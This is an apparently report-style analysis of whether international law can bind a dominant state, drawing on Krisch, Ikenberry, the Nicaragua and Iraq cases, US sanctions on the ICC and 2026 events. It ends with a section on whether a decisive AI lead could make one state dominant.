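The Belgian case bears on how much Krisch has shown. He calls his examples illustrations rather than tests because there have been few strong states to study and they differed greatly. His examples also lack a comparison with ordinary states. *The Contested Authority and Legitimacy of International Law* treats replacing international law with domestic law as a strategy open to states in general, and weak states also decline inconvenient treaties. Strong states may attempt both no more often than other states but succeed more often. To find out, researchers would have to follow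 the same state as its lead in power grew and shrank.

Krisch also reports that Britain took part in more arbitrations than any other country in the nineteenth century, which fits his pattern poorly. After the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, it paid the United States about $15.5 million for damage done by warships British yards had built for the Confederacy. The United States was a rising power bordering Canada, so Britain had prudent reasons to pay. But Britain arbitrated with other countries too. It could usually decline arbitration, while small states often had to accept it whatever their chances, as the Swiss government complained in 1919.

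### What a law of hegemony would contain

Detlev Vagts asked what international law would look like if lawyers openly adapted it to a hegemon. He used "hegemon" for anything from an empire to a first among equals, so his answer covers both dominant and leading states. He took no position on whether the United States was a hegemon.

Sovereign equality would have to be abandoned, along with the rule against intervening in other states. Vagts's model is a 1903 treaty in which Cuba agreed that the United States might intervene to preserve Cuban independence and a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Carl Schmitt admired this clause. Its terms were so vague that the United States, which interpreted them, could decide what they meant.

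A hegemon would also avoid organisations in which smaller states might combine to frustrate it. It would have to abolish the rule that a treaty obtained by coercion is void, such as the one by which Germany made Czechoslovakia accept a protectorate in 1939.

Customary law would cause a hegemon less trouble, because a practice hardly counts as general if the strongest state does not take part in it. In a 1900 case about captured fishing boats, dissenting US Supreme Court justices found it hard to conceive of a universal law of the sea that Britain had not accepted. A hegemon can also break an established custom and have others praise the breach as the start of a new one.

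Vagts gave two reasons why a hegemon would still have a use for law. The states under it need to know what it expects of them, and it needs rules for trade. Both reasons would apply even to a dominant state that nobody could punish, so they are a good argument against the existence claim. But rules that set out what the strongest state expects of weaker ones resemble instructions, and a system made up mainly of such rules would fully confirm the equality claim.

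### The case for a sponsor

One school of thought reverses Oppenheim's thesis by holding that international order needs a single strong state. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so severe partly because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Political scientists developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a hegemon, usually what this report calls a leading state, supplies the order that other states enjoy.

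The theory rests on the same free-riding that weakens coalitions. Suppose naval patrols on a trade route cost 10 a year and are worth 100 a year in total to the states that use it. If twenty states share the benefit equally, each gains 5, so none will pay for the patrols alone, and each may hope that the others will. But if one state has 40 per cent of the trade, it gains 40 and will pay the full 10 itself. It can also choose which route to patrol.

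In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane replied that institutions can outlast the state that sponsored them. Byers summarises this finding by saying that regimes sometimes "develop a life of their own". Institutions give governments information about one another and make cheating easier to detect, so governments have reason to keep them. They are also easier to maintain than to create. If the patrols cost only 3 a year once the bases and procedures exist, each of the twenty equal states would rather pay the whole cost than lose them.

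Keohane's reply concerns a leading state in decline, so it does not bear on Oppenheim's thesis. As such a state declines, others catch up with it, and the balance of power becomes more secure. His argument gives reason to think that law can survive the loss of the state that sponsors it. It does not address whether law can restrain a sponsor that no other state can check, and Krisch complains that Keohane's school has often neglected the role of institutions under dominance.

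The American law professors Hakimi and Cogan (2025) give the fullest recent account of the sponsor's importance in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*. They argue that law has authority because many states take part in making it, but that it cannot put its own policies into effect. A powerful state can carry out policies but needs law to give them authority. On their account, law and national power therefore each gain by supporting the other, on conditions, and each changes the other in the process.

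On their account, the legal system that developed after 1945 had four distinctive features, and American power helped to sustain all of them:

| Feature of the system | Examples of American support |
|---|---|
| Governments conducted far more of their relations in legal form | It helped draft major treaties, including some it never joined |
| Permanent international institutions multiplied | It gave over $21 billion to 179 international bodies in the 2022 fiscal year |
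| The law protected states and their borders | It defended dozens of allies and acted against the annexation of Kuwait |
| The law regulated much more of what states do, even at home | It promoted rules on trade and the environment, and its navy guarded shipping routes |

Hakimi and Cogan expect all four features to come under strain as American support declines. They assume this decline without trying to prove it, but the assumption is reasonable given the current American administration's retreat, which ORF's *Trump 2.0* (2026) interprets as a continuation of Krisch's pattern. Hakimi and Cogan list American abuses at length and say they would prefer a more balanced world. They object that many lawyers think of power only as something for law to restrain, and so have not asked who will sustain the law next.

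Their evidence shows how much the United States contributed, but not what would have happened without it. The United States strongly supported the system throughout the period, but for the first four and a half decades the Soviet Union was a counterweight to it. States concluded the United Nations Charter, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the convention on the law of the sea before that rivalry ended, and created the World Trade Organization and the modern international criminal courts afterwards. The system's growth during the rivalry could be due to American support, to the Soviet counterweight, or to both.

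The sponsor thesis is also easier to reconcile with Oppenheim than it first appears. Norland might enforce its neighbours' herring quotas while ignoring its own, and the effectiveness claim concerns only Norland's own quota. Anyone who judged the law by the number of treaties and courts might still think it was working well.

### Restraint without an enforcer

In *The Peace Agenda in a Multipolar World*, the Yale law professors Bâli and Moyn (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the decline of American power. They think an order based on mutual restraint is more likely to be stable when no single power can credibly claim to enforce the rules for everyone else. They do not want to restore the old order, because in their view the United States and its allies weakened the ban on force by repeatedly claiming exceptions to it, which other states then learned to use.

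Bâli and Moyn's argument relies on reciprocity. If several powers are strong, each can use the exceptions that its rivals claim. A government that stretches the right of self-defence to attack a neighbour must expect a rival to use the same argument against one of its own allies. A single superpower has less to fear from such precedents. Bâli and Moyn therefore propose a short list of commitments for the G20, the forum of the largest economies. States would limit their claims of self-defence, refuse to accept annexations, stop fighting one another through proxies, and withhold weapons that predictably assist aggression or atrocities.

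This is close to Oppenheim's thesis, though Bâli and Moyn present it as a political programme and not as a condition for law to exist. Nobody can check their forecast yet. They acknowledge that a world of several powers could become more violent if each claims a region for itself, and that a state that restrains itself while others do not may be left exposed. Rivals can also agree to tolerate one another's exceptions to the law. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept one another in check, but they did so at Poland's expense by dividing its territory among themselves.

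The disagreement with Hakimi and Cogan narrows once we separate rules that require states to show restraint from rules that require someone to provide a service. A ban on annexation needs no funding if all the great powers obey it, and fear that rivals would cite a violation as precedent may be enough to make them obey. Courts, health agencies and naval patrols need money every year, which that fear does not provide. A more even distribution of power could therefore strengthen the law on force between great powers while its courts and agencies ran short of funds. Small states would have reason to worry about both the rules and the services, because an invaded country needs others to come to its aid as well as a rule against invasion.

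### Whether privilege grows with the lead

Krisch's material allows a rough check of the equality claim's prediction about privilege, and the result is mixed.

Writing in 2004, he judged that American military superiority far exceeded that of any great power in the previous thousand years, with the United States accounting for almost half of the world's military spending. The equality claim implies that the United States should then have held greater formal privileges than Victorian Britain, but it held fewer. Britain had treaties with nearly 600 Indian states, and some of its treaties with Indian rulers made their inferiority explicit. Krisch attributes the change to decolonisation, which made open hierarchy in law very hard to defend.

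The American record alone supports the same conclusion. In 1968 the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to all other members. The United States obtained that privilege with the cooperation of its rival superpower, the Soviet Union. Thirty years later it had no such rival, yet it failed to win an exception for its mines in Korea from the treaty banning landmines, and it failed to secure the control it wanted the Security Council to have over the International Criminal Court. In a 1998 epilogue, Grewe suggested that the United States might reshape the law less than earlier leading states had, because a wider international community now had a say.

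The United States has used informal privilege to avoid obligations without a written exemption. It stayed out of the landmine treaty, and it used the Security Council and many bilateral agreements to protect its soldiers from the International Criminal Court. The equality claim is therefore better supported by which rules states can escape in practice than by the text of treaties.

A balance among the great powers did little for the weaker party in British India, as in Antigua's dispute. Britain had powerful rivals in Europe, but none of them would help an Indian prince. Britain was practically dominant over the princes, and its treaties with them reflected that. Cuba was in much the same position with the United States in 1903.

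Neither Britain nor the United States could defy the whole world, so their records are little evidence of how a state that could would act. Cosnard, who thinks sovereign equality has survived American predominance, concedes that the legal system could not resist a determined takeover by a less benevolent superpower.

### Rome and its allies

Rome came closer to dominance than any of Grewe's powers. After it destroyed the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BCE, no combination of states around the Mediterranean could match it. That same year, after King Antiochus IV invaded Egypt, a Roman envoy told him to withdraw, drew a circle around him in the sand, and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it. Antiochus agreed. Rome dominated the Mediterranean region but not the known world, since Parthia remained independent.

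Even as the dominant power, Rome left many kingdoms and cities formally independent and dealt with them by treaty, though some treaties obliged the other side to acknowledge Rome's *maiestas*, or superior dignity. Vagts, relying on the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, reports that Roman lawyers compared client states to the clients of a Roman patron. The client owed loyalty and the patron owed protection, but these duties were not reciprocal, and Rome tended to define them in its own interest.

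The peace of 201 BCE between Rome and Carthage remained in force for half a century, but in practice only Carthage had to obey it. The treaty forbade Carthage to fight even in Africa without Roman consent. Masinissa, the king of Numidia and an ally of Rome, then took Carthaginian land piece by piece. Carthage appealed to Rome, whose commissioners usually sided with Masinissa or left him in possession. When Carthage finally fought back, Rome treated this as a breach, went to war, and destroyed the city in 146 BCE. The case clearly illustrates both the effectiveness claim and the equality claim.

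The existence claim has less support, because weaker states continued to settle disputes by rules. Around 138 BCE, two Greek cities, Sparta and Messene, both claimed the same border district. The Roman Senate referred the case to a third city, Miletus, where a jury of 600 citizens decided for Messene by 584 votes to 16. The Senate had limited the jury to deciding which city held the land when the Roman general Mummius was in Greece. Because the procedure was Greek and older than Roman rule but the test came from Rome, the result is hard to classify as purely international law or purely Roman law.

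Law between states ended for many of Rome's partners. Krisch describes how Rome turned allies into provinces when the old arrangements became too burdensome, especially after rebellions. Rome then governed them under its own statutes, and their position became a question of Roman constitutional law. But the treaties ended with annexation, which could come long after Rome became dominant. Egypt, which Rome rescued from Antiochus in 168 BCE, remained a kingdom until 30 BCE.

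Krisch attributes such delays to the burdens of direct rule, which requires officials and soldiers and provokes resentment. Empires have therefore rarely chosen it first. Athens never adopted it, and Britain long preferred treaties with Indian princes. If he is right, states under a dominant power may keep their separate existence, and some law between them, largely because they would be hard to govern directly. That protection would weaken if direct rule became easier.

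## Why the strongest state might obey, and the record of the United States

A strong state might have several reasons to obey the law even when nobody can force it to. One is to save effort. Rome, for example, let Egypt remain a kingdom for more than a century, probably to avoid the burden of governing it. If any of these reasons would still move a state that had nothing to fear from other states, Oppenheim was wrong to think that an over-powerful state will naturally disobey. But many of the reasons depend on other states' ability to resist, even if only by being hard to police.

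### The practical benefits of rules

Krisch lists three practical benefits of law for a strong state: less bargaining, easier enforcement, and protection after the state has declined. All three come from Lisa Martin's *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (1992).

Krisch points out that general rules no longer save a state bargaining once it can set the rules by itself. Negotiating is then slower than issuing instructions and may lead to avoidable compromises. With its old ships, Norland might want a general herring treaty to avoid five separate quarrels, but with its new ships it could announce the quotas itself.

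The saving on enforcement lasts longer, because even a state that nobody can defeat has to catch the boats that fish illegally at night, and fewer will do so if the fishermen think the rules are fair. A dominant state might therefore consult its neighbours and make some concessions. But it would concede no more than the extra patrols would cost, which is probably far less than it could gain by taking a neighbour's territory.

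A rule that protects the strongest state after it declines works like insurance. Suppose the state loses 1 a year by keeping the rule while it leads. Once another state overtakes it, the old leader gains 2 a year because the rule restrains the new one. The totals below use the discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier examples.

| Years the state expects to lead | Cost of the rule while it leads | Benefit of the rule afterwards |
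|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| For ever | 10 | 0 |

On these figures, obeying the rule as insurance is worthwhile only if the state expects to lose its lead within about ten years. A state that was sure of staying ahead would gain nothing from such insurance. The calculation assumes that the newcomer will keep the rule, which Oppenheim would have doubted if the newcomer were dominant.

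### Restraint after victory

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) gives the best-known account of why a strong state might bind itself. He asks what states do with the power they gain by winning a major war. The winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone, including itself. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner offers to restrain its power if they commit to an order that suits it. Britain made a limited bargain of this kind in 1815. The United States went much further between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and NATO.

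Contrary to Oppenheim, Ikenberry expects a larger gap in power to make the bargain easier, because the winner can more easily give up short-term gains and the other states have more reason to want protection from it. Events after the Cold War gave him some support. Many theorists expected the Western alliances to weaken once they had no common enemy, but the alliances survived. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry, 1998) attributed their survival to binding institutions and American restraint.

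But the bargain works only if the weaker states' cooperation is worth having and they are able to refuse it. A dominant state might get what it wanted without their consent, and they would have little reason to believe its promises, since nobody could enforce them. Ikenberry thinks democracies make more believable promises than other states, which would make the strong state's credibility depend on its own institutions. He also concedes that after 1945 the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible".

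Martin later gave a reason to think that American restraint depended partly on having a rival. In Harvard Magazine's *Self-Binding* (2004), she explained that American officials after 1945 expected their lead to be temporary and wanted strong allies against future threats, especially the Soviet Union. She also cited the New Deal, which had accustomed them to economic regulation at home. By 2004 the Soviet Union was gone, and Martin thought this partly explained why the United States was turning away from multilateral agreements. Leaders without a serious rival may hope to stay on top permanently and see less value in allies. She considered this a mistake, since acting alone is expensive. Her explanation still fits Oppenheim's view, because it implies that the United States bound itself more tightly when another state could threaten it.

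### The price of legitimacy

Governments and peoples who regard a strong state's position as legitimate obey that state without weighing the consequences of disobedience. Law can help create this legitimacy, but Krisch argues that legal institutions do so only if they remain somewhat independent of the strong state. A court that never ruled against its sponsor would convince few people that its rulings were law. The strong state therefore has to choose how much freedom of action to give up to look legitimate, and so has a reason to lose some cases and comply with the rulings.

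Krisch distinguishes three audiences for legitimacy: the other important powers, the weaker states under the strong state's influence, and its own public. A dominant state could ignore the other powers. It would value the good opinion of weaker states mainly because they would then need less policing. When two superpowers compete, each works harder to maintain its legitimacy because a disaffected ally may join the other, but a dominant state has no competitor for its allies to join.

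The strongest state's own public can obstruct it regardless of the balance of power abroad, but that public may not care whether its government acts legally. Krisch notes that states with a universal mission, such as revolutionary France, tend to think their cause justifies their actions and to care less about procedures that others accept.

### Norms and judges at home

A government may also keep a rule because its officials think breaking it would be wrong, or never consider breaking it. The American lawyer Harold Koh calls this internalisation. In his theory, as *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) summarises it, international rules enter a country's domestic law, and its officials and judges then learn to follow them as their own. This reason for obedience requires no foreign power, so it is the most serious challenge to Oppenheim.

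It is also hard to observe. A sceptic can say that most governments do not commit genocide simply because they have no wish to. Better evidence comes from cases in which a state's own judges make it accept a loss for the sake of someone powerless.

One such person was Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni former driver for Osama bin Laden, whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay. In 2006 the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to three, that the military commission President Bush had created to try him violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. Reciprocity cannot explain the ruling, since al-Qaeda did not observe the Conventions and no state was threatening to retaliate. The government accepted that a basic article of the Conventions protected such prisoners. But within four months Congress authorised new commissions and barred detainees from relying on the Conventions in court.

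American judges have also prevented compliance. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, most of them on death row, because the authorities had not told them of their right to help from their consulate. President Bush instructed the state courts to obey. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the ruling without an act of Congress and that the president could not impose it on Texas by himself. Texas executed one of the 51, José Medellín, that August.

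Domestic courts can therefore restrain a state that foreigners cannot, as the British judge did in the case of the *Louis*, but only as far as domestic law allows and the rest of the government obeys them. Why a government should obey its own judges is a puzzle similar to Oppenheim's.

### Constitutions as a comparison

The law professors Jack Goldsmith, one of the sceptics about custom, and Daryl Levinson argue that constitutional law has the same defect that people criticise in international law, because nobody stands above the government to enforce it. Judges cannot do so, since they are part of the government and control neither its money nor its soldiers. Yet popular presidents leave office after two terms, and California, with more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming, accepts the same number of senators.

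Oppenheim reasoned that states need a balance because there is no central authority above them. The comparison weakens this argument because it shows that law can bind the most powerful body in a country without any authority above it. But James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", would restrain a determined majority. He proposed dividing power among officials who would defend their own shares of it, so that ambition would "counteract ambition".

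Later explanations of why constitutions work also tend to involve more than one holder of power. A party in office may let its opponents speak freely because it expects to be in opposition one day. The political scientist Barry Weingast suggests that a government respects the rights of two groups if both would rebel when it violated either group's rights. The first mechanism is reciprocity and the second is coalition, and Oppenheim's defenders find both between states. Goldsmith and Levinson think it is no coincidence that theories of the separation of powers and of the balance of power arose at about the same time.

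Levinson later developed the comparison in a book, *Law for Leviathan*. In its introduction, which he circulated with the chapter *Personal Morality and Political Justice*, he cites the maxim that "power can only be controlled by power". He adds that a constitution can divide power on paper without dividing it in fact. The competition that Madison expected between president and Congress almost vanishes when one party controls both. In his view, whether power is actually divided depends on whether rival groups in society hold it.

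The comparison therefore weakens Oppenheim's thesis as he stated it, because the division of power that law requires need not be between states. It also supports a more general thesis, that law restrains power only where someone else has power too. Even this may be too strong, since Goldsmith and Levinson allow that governments may obey out of habit, moral conviction or respect for fair procedure. They take no position on how much each of these contributes.

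Divided power at home might make a dominant state treat its own citizens lawfully, but it is a weak guarantee for foreigners. In Weingast's example, each group defends the other because it might be the next victim. When a government breaks a treaty with a distant country, its citizens have much less reason to fear that they will be next. Foreigners also cannot vote or easily rebel, and internal divisions protect them mainly when a domestic group takes up their cause, as the British abolitionists did for enslaved Africans.

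*Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* (2025), a review of Levinson's book, argues that he wrongly assumes law must control people to work. The review treats legal authority as an entitlement to make decisions, which empowers people even when they cannot coerce anyone. This is a good reply to the existence claim, since an injured state that cannot enforce its right may still use it to make demands and win allies. It is a weaker reply to the effectiveness claim because, as the review notes, a citizen whose right the government has violated has a legal claim, but "the government retains control". A dominant state likewise retains control when a small state has a claim against it.

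### Nicaragua against the United States

In April 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, in the most famous case of a small state suing a great power. The United States was arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and its Central Intelligence Agency had recently arranged the mining of Nicaragua's harbours.

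The United States accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. It also argued that Nicaragua had never validly accepted the court's jurisdiction, and that a continuing armed conflict was a matter for the Security Council. The judges ruled that the six months' notice still applied and decided in November 1984 that they could hear the case. The United States then stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it ended its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction.

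On the substance, the United States argued that it was helping El Salvador, whose rebels received weapons from Nicaragua. In June 1986 the court rejected this defence by twelve votes to three. It held that the right of self-defence requires an armed attack, that supplying arms to rebels is not one, and that El Salvador had not asked for help as the victim of one when the American operations began. The court found that the United States had unlawfully used force by laying the mines and attacking ports and oil installations, and had unlawfully intervened by supporting the contras. It therefore owed Nicaragua reparation. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' atrocities, because the evidence did not show that it had directed those operations.

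The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented. He thought Nicaragua's support for the Salvadoran rebels was serious enough to count as an armed attack. The British judge, Robert Jennings, warned that a narrow definition of self-defence was dangerous while the United Nations could not protect the victims of such aggression.

Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution in October 1986. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to urge compliance with the judgment but could not enforce it. Congress approved $100 million for the contras that same year. Nicaraguan voters removed the Sandinistas in 1990, and the new government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the case in 1991. The United States never paid any reparation.

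The case is poor evidence for Oppenheim's thesis, though it is often cited as proof that law cannot bind the strong. The Soviet Union was then a rival superpower and was arming Nicaragua, so a balance of power existed, yet the United States still did not obey. This does not refute Oppenheim, who never claimed that a balance was enough.

Some restraint came from inside the United States. After the mining became public, the Senate condemned it by 84 votes to 12. Congress banned military aid to the contras later in 1984, although officials evaded the ban by secretly sending them money, including profits from arms sales to Iran. Congress lifted the ban in 1986 but refused further military aid in 1988. None of these votes enforced the court's judgment. Many members feared another Vietnam or resented the president's secrecy, so Nicaragua benefited from a dispute largely about American power and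 lives.

The United States has since tended to respond to unwelcome cases by withdrawing from the treaties that allowed them. After the ruling about the Mexican prisoners, it left the agreement that had allowed Mexico to sue. In 2018 it ended a treaty that Iran had used to sue it, and left another agreement after the Palestinians brought a case. Treaty law generally allows such withdrawals, and because of them the country less often has to choose between obeying a judgment and defying it.

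### Iraq in 2003

The United States had no rival of comparable strength when it invaded Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council had made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In November 2002 the Council unanimously declared Iraq in breach of that obligation, offered it a final opportunity to comply, and warned of "serious consequences".

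The United States and Britain argued that the breach ended the ceasefire and revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990. Opponents, including France and Russia, replied that the Council had given that permission in order to free Kuwait, and that only the Council could decide the consequences of a new breach. They could quote the American ambassador, who had told the Council at the vote that the 2002 resolution contained no "hidden triggers". The United States, Britain and Spain sought another resolution but gave up when they could not get it passed. The invasion began in March 2003. Most international lawyers outside the governments involved considered it illegal, as did the United Nations Secretary-General, Kofi Annan.

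International law and the Security Council did not prevent the 2003 Iraq war, and no coalition formed against the United States. But acting without the Council's authority probably made the war more expensive. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and many allies stayed out. According to Martin, the United States soon returned to the United Nations for help setting up an interim government and asked other countries to share the burden of reconstruction. It gave up trying to get more foreign troops.

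It is hard to know how much the war's illegality contributed to these difficulties, because many governments also thought the war unwise. Either way, the United States faced them because it needed bases, soldiers and money from other states. A state that could occupy and rebuild a country by itself would not have needed to go back for help.

### Withdrawals and the campaign against the criminal court

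In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the United Nations' framework convention on climate change. Its departures from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement took effect in the same month. The administration said that such bodies wasted American money and threatened American sovereignty. Most of these treaties let their members leave, so withdrawing from them broke no international rule, although critics at home doubted that a president could abandon a Senate-approved treaty without consulting the Senate. The exit from the World Health Organization was less clearly lawful. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed, but it left with dues unpaid.

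The United States never joined the International Criminal Court, so its campaign against the court has relied on sanctions rather than withdrawal. The court tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. It has investigated Americans' conduct in Afghanistan, and in 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for the prime minister of Israel, an American ally that is also not a member. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor and one of her colleagues in 2020, lifted those sanctions in 2021, and began to impose new ones on the court's staff in 2025. In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, the Japanese judge Tomoko Akane. AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) reports that the court called this a "flagrant attack" on its independence.

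On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans, according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. Van den Berg reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) that they could cripple the court's work and that its 125 member states planned to discuss at their annual meeting how to delay or soften them.

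Rubio objects on legal grounds that the court pursues officials "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction" (quoted in Massoud, 2026, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*). The court's defenders answer that any country may try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and that members have merely passed this power to the court. They can add that the United States welcomed the court's warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, although Russia had not consented either.

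It is harder to say which rule the sanctions themselves break. A state has few obligations to an organisation it has not joined, and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention under customary law. The sanctions still bear on the equality claim, because the United States is using them to seek in practice an exemption it could not obtain when other states wrote the court's treaty. Lligadas González (2026), in *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law*, sees them as going beyond the withdrawal that Krisch described, to "an active effort to undermine" the institutions that support the law. Other states can still keep a court after one state withdraws, but these sanctions may prevent them from doing so.

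### Force in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran, and fighting between the two countries resumed in 2026. The United States told the Security Council that the June strikes were collective self-defence on behalf of Israel, which was already at war with Iran, and were meant to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Critics replied that Iran had no such weapon and that a possible future danger is not an armed attack. Vattel would have recognised this dispute, which is about how probable a danger must be before a state may strike first.

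In September 2025 the United States began sinking boats it suspected of carrying drugs through the Caribbean, and later the Pacific. By the end of the year the strikes had killed more than a hundred people. The administration said it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and could treat the crews as combatants. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, and many others answered that smugglers are criminal suspects, whom a state may arrest and try but not kill unless they pose an immediate threat to life.

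On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked military targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. The American government described this as a law-enforcement operation against a man an American grand jury had indicted. It also denied that Maduro was the lawful president, since he had kept power after a 2024 election that the opposition appears to have won.

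The argument is weak as international law. An American warrant does not authorise an arrest in Venezuela. The UN Charter's ban on force still applied, since Venezuela had not consented, the Security Council had not authorised the operation, and there had been no armed attack. If sending weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, as the International Court of Justice held in 1986, smuggling drugs can hardly be one. A stolen election would not change this, because the ban protects the state and not only the government in office. The United States had used similar arguments in 1989, when it invaded Panama and brought its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida for trial.

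President Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time. In 2004 Krisch had used direct colonial rule as his example of something that norms had made inconceivable for a great power. The norm still has some force, since in practice Washington left Maduro's vice-president in charge and put pressure on her. But an internalised norm should have kept Trump from proposing such rule in public.

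Russia and China condemned the operation but did nothing to reverse it, and the American veto ruled out action by the Security Council. The Senate voted to take up a resolution against using further force in Venezuela without congressional approval. Two senators then changed their minds under pressure from the president, and the vice-president's tie-breaking vote defeated the resolution. The president's party controlled both houses, so the outcome roughly fits Levinson's point about parties.

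The dispute over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, went differently that same month. Trump wanted to acquire the island and at first would not rule out force. On 17 January he announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. The European Union considered retaliating against American exports worth about €93 billion, share prices fell, and several Republican senators objected. Four days later he ruled out force and dropped the tariffs, saying that he had reached the framework of a deal with the head of NATO.

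The Charter protects Venezuela and Denmark equally, but Denmark had much stronger friends. The effectiveness claim would predict this pattern, but one comparison cannot establish the claim. Unlike Venezuela, Denmark is also a democracy and a US ally, and investors and senators may have influenced Trump more than Europe's threats did.

### A leading state's conduct as evidence

The United States has breached international law many times, but its breaches do not closely match how far it led other states in power. It invaded Grenada and Panama and helped the contras while the Soviet Union still existed. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The Cold War balance restrained the superpowers from attacking each other, but it gave little protection to small states in or near their spheres of influence.

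The more recent change also fits poorly with a simple version of the thesis. Martin linked the American retreat from multilateral agreements to the absence of a serious rival. China is a far stronger rival now than it was in 2004, yet the United States has moved further from those agreements. Who governs in Washington seems to have mattered more than small changes in the balance of power. Defenders of Oppenheim can reply that the thesis concerns the difference between a leading state and a dominant one, and that the United States has remained in the same category throughout.

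That reply is correct, but it also means they can't use American misconduct as evidence for the thesis. American good behaviour doesn't refute the thesis either. When the United States dropped the Greenland tariffs or returned to the United Nations over Iraq, other states had something it wanted or could do something it feared. *Hamdan* is closer to evidence against Oppenheim, because the prisoner had no power and no state was threatening reprisals. But allies whose help the United States wanted against terrorism had been complaining about Guantánamo for years, and Congress soon undid part of the ruling.

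The existence claim fits the evidence poorly, even in a period of open hostility to international institutions. In *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, Kahler (2026) finds "persistent resilience" alongside the defection of major powers, and expects middle powers, regional bodies and private organisations to build whatever order comes next. The United States still gives legal reasons for its actions, though many of them are poor. But because the United States is not dominant, this evidence shows only that international law can survive misconduct by the leading state.

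In the American record, reputation and the habit of consultation quickly stopped restraining a government that no longer valued them. Dependence on other states was a more lasting reason to obey, but a dominant state would have little of it. The remaining restraint is the strong state's own institutions, which the dispute over the International Criminal Court is now testing. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from punishing two American human rights advocates for working with the court's prosecutor, because the punishment would violate their freedom of speech. Three of the court's judges are now suing in the United States to overturn the sanctions against them and the presidential order behind those sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The advocates could rely on rights that the American constitution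 gives to Americans, but it is less certain that the constitution protects the judges, who are foreigners.

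## Whether a decisive lead in AI would remove the counterweight

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the technology to create a dominant state, perhaps within a few years and without a war of conquest. We cannot tell from the American record what international law would be worth to such a state.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and to "sustain that position indefinitely". A state with this advantage is dominant and can also keep other states from catching up, whereas dominance alone could end after five years.

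### How a small lead could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses proponents' statements to reconstruct the argument that a lead in AI could become decisive. On this account, AI systems eventually do most AI research. Progress then no longer depends on the number of human experts, and it accelerates as each generation of AI designs the next. The state that is ahead at that point pulls away from the rest. It uses its AI to invent weapons, break into foreign computers and run factories, until it can easily disarm its rivals. It can then make its position permanent by forcing them to stop their own AI programmes.

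The leader could pull further ahead even though its rivals' progress would also accelerate once their AI took over research. Suppose the ability of the best AI doubles every seven months, by some measure, and a rival is seven months behind. The leader's AI is then twice as able as the rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same seven-month lag makes the leader's AI 128 times as able. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". But if progress then runs into a limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, the rival will reach the same limit seven months later. A short lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible before the rival catches up.

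*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents could do the work of skilled employees, "effectively turning capital into labor", so that a country's economic strength would depend more on its stock of AI chips than on its population. AI could also speed up the invention of weapons of every kind. The paper distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", the leading state could subdue its opponents with cyberweapons or advanced drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear those weapons.

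Only a strategic monopoly would make a state dominant in the sense used here. A state with subnuclear dominance would still be only a leading state, however large its lead.

### Why the argument turns on nuclear retaliation

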